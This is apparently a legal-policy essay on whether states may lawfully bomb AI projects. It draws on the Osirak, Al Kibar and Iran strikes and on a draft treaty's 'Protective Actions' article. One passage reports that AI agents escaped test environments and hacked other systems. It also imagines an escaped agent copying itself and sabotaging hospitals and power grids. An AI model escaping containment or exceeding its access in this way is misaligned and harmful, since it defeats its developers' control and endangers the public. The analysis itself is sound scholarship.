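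The 2002 reading avoids the problem of dates by dropping imminence, but it permits far too much. Suppose a project had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected loss would be 800,000 lives, many more than a conventional strike on one data center would normally kill. A rule based only on gravity and probability would allow the strike, even though the project was 99.99% likely to be harmless. It would also allow other states to bomb the attacker's own AI projects if they carried the same risk.

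### Forecasts made by AI

Some lawyers think AI itself could weaken the case for requiring imminence. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), propose that AI systems should be able to authorize force against grave threats that are not imminent. They accept that current law does not generally allow this.

Grimal and Pollard start from the difficulty of showing that force is a last resort when the threat is years away. In their example, a system in 2021 detects a threat that may not materialize until 2029. The system would forecast whether force will be necessary in 2029, somewhat as a chess engine calculates a game to the end, instead of assessing whether it is necessary in 2021. It would also estimate the consequences after the war. It could act early if that would cause less harm than waiting.

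The opposing view is that AI leaves the legal framework essentially unchanged. AI can decide to use force or supply reasons for using it, but how or why a state decided does not matter under the law on resort to force. Lawyers will have to work out what imminence means for AI, as they do for any new weapons technology, but the threshold for an armed attack stays the same.

Both arguments are about AI that helps a government decide whether to fight, not about strikes on the people who build AI. Grimal and Pollard's reasoning would help advocates of such strikes if someone could reliably forecast what a project would produce. The chess comparison suggests why reliable forecasts are unlikely any time soon. A chess engine has the rules and the position of every piece, while a government judging a foreign AI project may not know what the developers are training, let alone what the result will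 do.

### Alternatives and the amount of force

Before a strike, a government would have to consider diplomacy, sanctions and cutting off the project's supply of chips. In its advice to the Security Council, the United Nations panel asked only for reasonable grounds to believe that alternatives to force would fail, and did not insist that states try every one. A coalition that had spent two years negotiating and blocking chip shipments would still have a far stronger case than one that bombed a site a week after discovering it.

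A state that is building the same technology has a further problem in claiming self-defense. In 2026 the United States claimed that it had to strike Iran first because Iran would retaliate against it for an Israeli attack. Eliav Lieblich, a law professor quoted by D'Alessandra, argues that a state involved in the original attack must first end its own involvement. The same principle could apply to an AI race. If China were rushing to build superintelligence mainly because the United States was doing so, an American offer to stop if China did would be an obvious alternative to bombing.

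Proportionality would be the easiest premise to satisfy if all the others were true, because destroying a few buildings is a modest response to a real and imminent threat of extinction. Even against a danger that large, the attacker could lawfully use only the force needed to stop it. If cutting the power lines to the site would stop the training for long enough, the attacker could not lawfully destroy the whole campus. A strike that could not stop the project, for example because copies of the model already existed elsewhere, would be hard to justify as necessary.

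### Three hard cases

Suppose a government openly trains an AI system to achieve military dominance. Attribution is simple, and the purpose is hostile in a broad sense. But many states seek military superiority, and seeking it is different from planning an attack. If the government also intends to use the system to intimidate its rivals, its threats could be unlawful, but they would not by themselves be an armed attack.

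The case changes if the government refuses to negotiate and announces that it will use the system to destroy a particular rival's nuclear forces as soon as training ends in two weeks. The rival could point to a commitment, a date and the lack of an alternative. It would have a serious claim to self-defense under the last-window test, and perhaps under the ordinary test of imminence. That claim would rest on the announced plan to attack and hardly at all on the amount of compute.

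Self-defense is much harder to justify against a reckless project with peaceful aims. A company trying to cure diseases might train far above the agreed limit and ignore warnings about losing control of its model. Nobody intends to attack, which is enough to fail the last-window test. If the host state tolerates serious danger to its neighbors, it may be breaking its duty not to let its territory be used to harm them. The neighbors could demand that the state end the breach, and they could take peaceful countermeasures, but the breach would not entitle them to bomb the company.

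International law also has a plea of necessity, which can excuse a state that breaks a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril. But necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. The only remaining legal route is authorization by the Security Council, which any permanent member can veto. This seriously weakens the legal case for strikes, because many advocates of AI limits fear reckless developers at least as much as hostile ones.

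The last case involves AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report that December. Nobody has to predict the intrusion in this case because it has already happened. But hacking is not generally an armed attack unless it causes harm comparable to that of a serious military strike, such as deaths or major physical destruction. Force is also unnecessary while the company can shut the agent down or its government can make it do so.

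A worse incident could satisfy more of the premises. Suppose an escaped agent was disabling hospitals and power stations in a neighboring country, the developer could not stop it, and the host government refused to help. The neighbor would be responding to continuing harm, as the British were when they burned the *Caroline*. It would still have to show that the harm counted as an armed attack even though no person was directing the agent. It would also have to find the right target, because bombing the data center where the agent was trained might not stop it if it had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

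## The strikes on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's Al Kibar reactor in 2007

Israel has twice bombed an unfinished foreign reactor in peacetime because it feared the reactor would help an enemy build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted no other peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941. Neither Iraq nor Syria had a nuclear weapon, so both cases show how states react to force against a danger that is still years away. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak, while most governments said nothing about the attack on Al Kibar.

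### What was known about Osirak

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a reactor can make plutonium from ordinary uranium placed in or around its core. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq the research reactor that became known as Osirak. That September, Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

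But Iraq had also joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which bars it from building nuclear weapons and obliges it to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After the raid, the agency's head, Sigvard Eklund, told the UN Security Council (*2288th Meeting*, 1981) that inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material that January. This included about 12 kilograms of French fuel enriched to 93%, which is pure enough for a weapon. He said inspectors would easily have noticed missing fuel. Iraq could have made a bomb's worth of plutonium a year only by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, which anyone looking at the reactor would have seen.

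Israel distrusted the inspections. Its UN ambassador, Yehuda Blum, pointed out that inspectors saw only what Iraq declared and visited at most three or four times a year, with advance notice. Iraq had also kept them out for a time in late 1980, during its war with Iran. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed at the site then and that inspectors later found all the fuel.

Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make varied widely. The Israelis expected about 8 kilograms a year. The CIA expected about 1 kilogram, or 10 if Iraq added a uranium blanket. The CIA thought the IAEA or the French would probably detect the blanket, so much of the disagreement was about what Iraq could do without anyone noticing.

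### The raid and Israel's justification

Before attacking the reactor, Israel urged European governments to stop helping the project, and Reiter reports that in April 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core with explosives at a French plant near Toulouse. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. Israel had chosen a late hour on a Sunday, hoping the workers would have gone home, but the dead included a French technician.

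Five days later Blum told the UN Security Council that Israel had exercised its right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. He argued that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused even to sign an armistice. He said that Iraq would have been able to build nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s and that years of diplomacy had failed. He added that Israel had learned the reactor might start running within a month, after which bombing it would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people.

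This deadline explains why Israel attacked in June, but it does not show that an Iraqi attack was imminent. Israel itself estimated that the first Iraqi bomb was years away. One delegate told the UN Security Council that Israel had not faced any proven, imminent attack. When others cited the *Caroline* test, Blum replied that it was absurd to apply a rule from before the nuclear age to a state threatened with nuclear destruction.

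Advocates of strikes on AI projects could use Blum's reply almost word for word, but not the argument about fallout, because bombing a data center does not become more dangerous for people nearby once a training run has started.

### Resolution 487

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted on June 19, strongly condemned the Osirak raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". The Council called on Israel not to carry out or threaten further attacks of this kind, and to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. It also affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress". All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favor.

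Iraq had wanted penalties that included mandatory sanctions and an end to military supplies for Israel. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Security Council Seeking Consensus Statement on Israeli Raid* reported that diplomats were negotiating a milder text to avoid an American veto, and the final resolution imposed no penalty.

Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, told the Council that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy and that its choice of means had damaged peace in the region. She also quoted President Ronald Reagan's view that Israel might sincerely have believed the attack was defensive. Her objections concern whether force was necessary, and a government that shared them could still consider a similar strike lawful once diplomacy had clearly failed. The resolution is thus strong evidence that states considered this raid illegal, but weaker evidence that they all rejected every use of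 force before an attack is imminent.

The UN Security Council's mention of threats was obviously aimed at Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin. According to Iraq's foreign minister, Begin had said that Israel would do all it could to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. Ireland told the Council that it found Israel's claim to a right to act this way in future "deeply worrying". A government that bombed a data center and promised to bomb any replacement would be claiming the same right.

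The Council also called the raid a serious threat to the IAEA's whole inspection system. Iraq had joined the NPT, which Israel never had, and had admitted inspectors. Any AI agreement that relied on inspections would be vulnerable in the same way, because a government has little reason to admit inspectors if a rival may bomb its data centers whatever they find.

### Did the raid stop an Iraqi bomb?

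Admirers of the Osirak raid believe it kept Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections blocked the program. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the raid delayed the program by up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the war, thanked the pilots for making the American job easier.

Reiter doubts that Osirak would ever have produced a bomb. Diverting enough plutonium for one would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times while French technicians were working there. France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

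Reiter also argues that the raid increased Saddam's determination. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had been in prison since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel and must build it in secret. By Reiter's account the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq switched to enriching uranium at hidden sites and stayed in the NPT partly to deceive other countries. It encouraged them to believe that the bombing had ended its nuclear work.

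Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses several new Iraqi sources and finds that the 1981 raid had mixed effects. The raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons.

The two accounts differ about the years before the raid. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered scientists to build a bomb, but the source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people familiar with the program have accused of exaggerating or lying. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no bomb program in 1981, Israel's raid helped bring about the kind of program it was meant to stop.

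Jeremy Tamsett makes the best defense of the raid that Reiter considers. He argues that enrichment proved too difficult for Iraq, so losing the reactor kept it from getting the bomb. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not worked out how to design a weapon by 1991 either, so more plutonium would not have given them a bomb in time for the war. By August 1990 they had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and were planning 1,000 more. Jafar expected these to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for one bomb.

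The raid may not have caused all of the program's growth, since Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988 and Saddam already feared Israel's nuclear arsenal. There is stronger evidence that the raid led Iraq to hide the work, because Saddam gave Jafar the order within months and cited Israel's aggression as the reason.

### Al Kibar

Syria had also joined the NPT, but it built its reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor, without telling the IAEA. The Associated Press's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that North Korea is believed to have built it.

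In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Al Kibar site. Bush refused, explaining later in a memoir that American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons program. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September.

Israel offered no legal justification for the attack on Al Kibar because it did not admit to it. It formally took responsibility only in 2018 (Ben-David, 2026, *Secret Syrian nuclear reactor on brink of creating atomic bomb materials*). Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, and President Bashar al-Assad said they had hit an unused military building.

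#### How silence reduced the pressure to retaliate

If Assad had admitted that Israel had destroyed a secret reactor, he would have had to explain why Syria was building one, and he would have looked weak if he did not retaliate. Because Israel did not boast about the raid, Assad could describe the loss as trivial and avoid a war that Syria would probably have lost. Bush recalled suggesting that the United States and Israel eventually reveal the operation to isolate Syria. Olmert preferred secrecy because he did not want to pressure Assad into retaliating.

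This was still a gamble, since Israel could not be sure that Assad would prefer embarrassment to war. The secret lasted only until April 2008, when the United States published its evidence. By then, more than seven months after the strike, any demand in Syria for immediate revenge had weakened considerably.

#### Does silence count as acceptance?

Few governments protested the 2007 strike, and the Security Council adopted no resolution. Some lawyers take this as a sign that states have become more tolerant of strikes on secret nuclear programs. Their argument relies on the fact that customary law develops through what states do and what they accept as lawful.

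Other lawyers reply that governments may stay silent because they dislike the target, do not know the facts or want to avoid offending an ally. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a failure to react can be evidence of acceptance only if states were able to react and the circumstances called for it. Most governments in 2007 did not know what Israel had bombed, and Israel had not claimed a legal right that they could accept or reject. The silence has also not been complete. In its *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna says that Iran has condemned the attacks on Syria for more than a decade. Al Kibar is therefore much better evidence that a state can get away with such a strike than that the strike is lawful.

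#### What happened to Syria's program

Syria leveled the site within two months of the strike. It let inspectors visit in June 2008 but then refused any serious discussion of the site. The inspectors had found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from the Israeli bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. An IAEA Board resolution (2011) recorded the agency's conclusion that the building "was very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, reports that the Board found Syria in breach of its obligations, by nearly three votes to one, and referred the case to the Security Council.

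The IAEA confirmed that the building at Al Kibar was a reactor under construction only in September 2026, after rebels had overthrown Assad in late 2024 and the new government had given inspectors access (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The agency also verified about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal at a related site, including 55 tons in fuel rods. The bombing had destroyed the reactor but left a large stock of fuel, which Syria hid from inspectors for almost 19 years.

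The inspectors have not reported any attempt to rebuild the Al Kibar reactor, so the strike there seems to have worked better than the one on Osirak. The civil war that began in 2011 probably also helped prevent a revival. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the reactor was "almost completed" and very efficient at making material for weapons, but that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). Even inspectors with full access to the ruins and the fuel could establish only what the reactor could do. A government deciding whether to bomb a foreign data center would have far less information about its owners' intentions.

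### Evidence from other attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), the most systematic study of whether such strikes work, assesses whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. It found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less successful, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

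The peacetime result is hard to generalize. Writing in 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, Osirak and Al Kibar, and historians still disagree about one of them. Both targets were also unusually easy to cripple. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. France, for example, refused to help Iraq's nuclear program after the raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected strikes on Iran to achieve less, because its program was more dispersed and it had the expertise to rebuild.

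Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that delayed a program came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, which is when international law gives them the least support. The same problem would probably arise with AI, because a project is easiest to stop while its chips are still in one place, perhaps years before anyone could show that its owners were about to attack.

### Could a strike on a data center go unmentioned?

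A strike on a large commercial data center would be harder to keep quiet than the one on Al Kibar. The locations of the biggest sites are already public. Customers would notice at once if their services failed, and the owner would have to explain the loss to investors and insurers. The host government might blame faulty power equipment for a small fire, but it could hardly do so for a missile attack on an entire campus. It would also have little reason to hide the attack, since the building was never a secret and admitting it had been hit would win sympathy abroad.

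A government is more likely to stay silent about an attack if the target is its own secret project in a remote area, especially one that breaks a treaty it has signed. Its leaders would then have the same reasons as Assad to say that the bombs had hit an empty building. An attacker could make silence more likely by using sabotage, which the government can more easily pass off as an accident.

Secrecy would also weaken the deterrence that most advocates of strikes want. If a coalition had issued a public warning of the kind Yudkowsky proposed, everyone would suspect that coalition as soon as a site exploded, and the host's leaders would find it much harder to play down the attack. Warning the host privately and saying nothing after the strike might avoid a war, but it would not deter governments that never learned of the warning or the strike.

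## The strikes on Iran's nuclear program in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. As at Osirak, the targets included sites under IAEA inspection. But Iran had several enrichment plants, some deep underground, rather than a single reactor.

### From the first strikes to a stalled peace

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to near weapons grade. In early 2025 American intelligence agencies believed that Iran could turn this material into weapons-grade uranium within days. They also believed that Iran was at least a year from having a warhead for a missile and had not decided to build one.

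The United States and Iran began new talks that April. On June 12 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its obligations to inspectors, and the next day Israel attacked nuclear sites, missile bases, military commanders and scientists. Another round of talks was due on June 15. On June 22 American stealth bombers dropped bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and submarines fired missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. The fighting stopped after 12 days.

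Negotiations resumed in February 2026, but on February 28 the United States and Israel launched a much broader campaign. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran attacked Israel, American bases and targets in Gulf states, including data centers, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. In a March letter, Iran (2026) complained that the attackers had bombed Natanz on two separate days and hit a structure 350 meters from the working nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

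The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on April 8 and signed a memorandum to end the war on June 17. Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that in the memorandum Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, while the United States promised to lift its sanctions. Fighting broke out again within about two weeks, and Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that the deadline for a final agreement passed on August 17 without one. In early December the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in March, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports.

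### How the attackers justified the strikes

On June 17, 2025, Israel told the UN Security Council that it had acted as a last resort against "the threat of imminent Iranian attacks". It called the operation the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel's deputy attorney general, Gilad Noam, also described the operation as part of an existing armed conflict with Iran.

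The United States (2025) reported its own strikes to the Council on June 27. It said it was defending Israel and itself, had exhausted peaceful measures, and had aimed only at the nuclear program. In a second letter, on March 10, 2026, the American ambassador to the UN, Michael Waltz (2026), wrote that Iran had again refused to negotiate in good faith. By then the American aims had grown to include destroying Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy.

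The fullest explanation is the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), an April 21 memorandum by the department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein. It states that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" and argues instead that the war had begun years earlier. Iran and the armed groups it supports had attacked American personnel and facilities more than 100 times between 2021 and 2024, and Iran had fired missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024. In Rubinstein's view, the June 2025 ceasefire only paused this conflict, because all sides kept planning for more fighting. On this view, a state already fighting in self-defense would not have to show again before each new operation that an attack is imminent or that force is necessary and proportionate.

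A footnote in the memorandum goes further, stating that the last effective opportunity to defend civilians against an Iranian nuclear attack "would be before it obtains a nuclear weapon". This claim is close to the preventive reading of self-defense that the Bush administration adopted in 2002, but the memorandum's main argument does not depend on it.

### Why most lawyers disagreed

Most international lawyers who commented on either campaign considered it illegal. More than 100 of them signed a letter about the 2026 war stating that Iran had not attacked Israel or the United States and that there was no evidence it was about to (reprinted in Globeistan, *Over 100 international law experts warn*, 2026). The advocacy group DAWN (2026) adds that Oman, which was mediating, had described the talks as a breakthrough the day before the strikes. Oman expected more talks the following week, which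 makes it hard to argue that force was the only means left.

The claim of an ongoing war drew the most detailed criticism. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) points out that Trump declared an "Official END" to the war in June 2025, and that in October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. It also argues that Rubinstein confuses IHL with *jus ad bellum*. Under IHL, capturing a single soldier can be enough to create an armed conflict, because the rule exists to protect the prisoner. It would be strange if that capture also freed a government from having to justify a bombing campaign. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

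Rubinstein's main authority, a 2016 speech by an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan, is also narrower than the memorandum suggests. Egan said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence before every action, but he did not say that it could stop assessing necessity and proportionality.

### The best arguments for the defense

The defenders had a stronger case in 2025. Nicholas Tsagourias, writing for the Lieber Institute, relied on the broad view of imminence that Britain and the United States had endorsed, which considers more than when the attack is expected. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said in April 2025 that Iran already had the material for a few warheads and was months, not years, from a weapon. Tsagourias thought that a state whose leaders had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction should not get the benefit of the doubt. The weakness in this argument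 is that a state can be months from a weapon without being about to use one. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had said that Iran was not building a bomb.

Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany gave the most careful version of the other argument in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). They considered Iran substantially involved in attacks on Israel by Hezbollah, the Houthis and other groups, and saw these attacks and Iran's own missile barrages as one continuous war, so Israel did not need a new armed attack to justify its strikes. Unlike Rubinstein, they still required the strikes to be necessary and proportionate. They thought the escalation could be justified because Israel reportedly had intelligence that Iran was close to assembling a bomb, and because the talks were going badly.

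The same two scholars found the 2026 campaign much harder to defend. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they note that ceasefires with Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah had ended or sharply reduced the fighting, and that the June strikes had set back the nuclear program. A few lawyers defended the 2026 campaign. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) disputes the critics' premise that no threat was imminent.

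### Michael Schmitt's two answers

Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, was open to Israel's case in June 2025 but rejected the case for a new attack in February 2026. He applied the last-window test both times.

Articles of War's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), which Schmitt wrote three days after the first attack, examines whether Iran was committed to attacking, whether it had the capability, and whether Israel had to act then or lose the chance. On commitment, Schmitt thought that a country that keeps threatening to destroy another should bear the risk of being misunderstood. On capability, Iran had no bomb, but it might assemble one secretly and store it too deep for Israel to reach. The last condition was the most doubtful, because Iran and the United States were due to meet two days after the first attack. Schmitt concluded that there were plausible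 ("colorable") arguments both that the attack was lawful and that it was not.

Shortly before the second campaign, Schmitt and two colleagues argued in Just Security that Israel no longer had even a colorable claim, because it was not facing its last chance to act. By February 2026, the June strikes had badly damaged Iran's program, Iran was negotiating, and it knew that its enemies were willing to bomb it. Its enemies could also do so again almost at will.

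This reasoning is a serious obstacle to repeated strikes on an AI project. If the first strike works and the attacker still controls the skies, it can wait, and so has little legal basis for a second strike. Under the State Department's theory, by contrast, the first strike would begin or continue a conflict in which later strikes need no new justification, so a coalition could bomb one data center and then keep bombing for years.

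### Did the reactions of other states loosen the rule?

At the Security Council in 2025, most states that addressed the legality of the American strikes doubted it. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone were among them, and only Israel clearly supported the strikes. After Israel's earlier attack on Iran, France and Germany had affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

Many Western governments were more supportive in 2026. Canada, Australia and Ukraine backed the operation. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with international norms but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy denied that the operation was legal, France criticized it, and China and Russia condemned it. The African Union condemned the operation and Iran's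 response.

These reactions are weak evidence of a new legal right, because most of the sympathetic governments either avoided the legal question or said that something else mattered more. Cohen and Shany compare this attitude to the view that some earlier interventions were "illegal but legitimate". The American defense is also weak evidence of a new right, because Rubinstein's memorandum relies mainly on self-defense against past attacks. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1986 that a state that breaks a rule but appeals to an exception within it tends to confirm the rule.

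The political consequences of breaking the rule have nevertheless weakened. In 1981 the United States voted to condemn Israel for bombing Osirak, whereas in 2026 it was one of the attackers and could veto any condemnation. A government planning to bomb an unpopular country's data center could reasonably expect some of its allies not to object, but it could expect much less sympathy if they liked or depended on the target country.

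### Damage, missing uranium and inspections

Trump announced in June 2025 that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed the program by only a few months. In July the Pentagon put the delay at closer to two years. The estimates may differ partly because they measured different things. Rebuilding a whole enrichment industry takes much longer than making one bomb from uranium and equipment that survived.

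Later evidence supports the claim of severe damage. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Shortly before the second campaign, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said Iran was "not enriching right now" but was trying to regain the ability. Two days after that campaign began, the White House (2026) told Congress that Iran was still seeking nuclear weapons "despite the success" of the 2025 strikes.

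After the bombing, it remained unclear what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60% on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency could not establish how much of the stockpile remained, what form it was in, or where it was.

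Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025. After the 2026 memorandum, Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But in the three months before the IAEA board met that November, inspectors saw only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear work. The Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on December 7 that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran would rebuild the damaged installations with its own expertise.

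How much Iran has rebuilt is unknown. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed in 2026 that Iran was renewing its nuclear and missile programs at new sites that bombs could not reach. Without inspections, outsiders must rely on intelligence agencies to judge whether that is true.

### Lessons for limits on AI

Most of the legal arguments for striking Iran could not be used against an AI project. Israel and the United States could cite missile barrages, attacks by armed groups and decades of threats, and most lawyers were still unconvinced that the strikes were legal. A coalition that wanted to bomb a company's data center in a country it was at peace with would have no such attacks or threats to cite. It would have to rely on the danger of the technology alone, which was the weakest part of the case against Iran.

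The effect on inspections may be an even bigger problem. Israel attacked one day after the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach. Supporters of the strikes can fairly reply that inspections were already failing, since Iran had been hiding nuclear material and activities from the agency for years. But before the bombing, inspectors at least knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared, and afterward they no longer did.

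Inspectors under an AI agreement could lose track of chips in the same way. Scher and colleagues' draft would keep every large cluster in a monitored facility. If a coalition bombed one of these facilities and the host government expelled the inspectors, nobody outside the country would know how many chips had survived or where they had gone.

Bombing also did not remove the need for an agreement. A year after the first strikes, the United States was again negotiating over the same uranium, and the memorandum it signed relied on IAEA inspectors to supervise the dilution. By then, Iran had been attacked twice during negotiations. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in November 2026 that Iran wanted an agreement that would ensure no further war (Reuters, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*, 2026). A government that stops a forbidden training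 run to avoid being bombed would want the same assurance, and the attacks on Iran make such an assurance from the United States less convincing.

Advocates of strikes can point out that Iran still had no known nuclear weapon in December 2026 and that the first campaign had stopped its known enrichment for months. That delay is an achievement if the attackers use the time well, but they attacked again less than nine months later, in a war that killed more than a thousand people in its first weeks and closed one of the world's main oil routes. A coalition planning a single raid on a data center would need to decide beforehand what it would do if the project's owners started to rebuild and refused inspections.

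## Whether a treaty can authorize strikes in advance

States could try to avoid arguments about self-defense by writing consent to military strikes into an AI treaty. Each member would agree that the others may attack its data centers if it tries to build superintelligence. Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement takes this approach and calls such attacks "Protective Actions". Lawyers disagree about whether a state can validly give this kind of consent, and a state that never joins the treaty has not given it.

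### What Article XII allows

Article XII states that developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) anywhere would threaten every party, and that self-defense may therefore require pre-emptive action. It allows any party to act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working toward ASI in violation of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to start. The target can be a party or a non-party.

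The draft does not define credible evidence, and it leaves the acting state to judge whether it has enough. The activity must also be aimed at developing or deploying ASI, so exceeding a limit is not sufficient. A company that secretly trained a medical model with more than 10^24 FLOP would break the agreement, but other governments could bomb its data center under Article XII only if they believed the company was really pursuing ASI.

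Parties are supposed to use force only as a last resort, after trying measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that thought its rival was weeks away from superintelligence would surely call that an emergency.

The permitted measures include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware or the facilities that support it. They must be necessary and proportionate. The acting state must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", although international humanitarian law would still impose its own limits. The state may not use the operation to take territory, change a government or pursue wider military goals.

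The acting state must also publish a statement when it attacks, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the targets, state the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met. This would rule out the long silence that helped Israel and Syria avoid a war after the Al Kibar strike. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant chips or equipment, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated.

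In return, parties promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as provocation or aggression, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. If the target is a party, it has made this promise too. But the promise covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, so a government that considered an attack disproportionate could argue that it had never agreed to tolerate it.

An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, reviews each action afterward. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can require the attacker to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against the attacker. This review is weak because the two countries most able to carry out a strike would be judging their own conduct. The draft requires the council to reach consensus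 before it orders a short-notice inspection or amends the agreement. If the same rule applied to reviews, either country could block a finding against itself. In another version of the text, *Article XII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council reports to a conference of all the parties, which would at least give other governments a chance to object.

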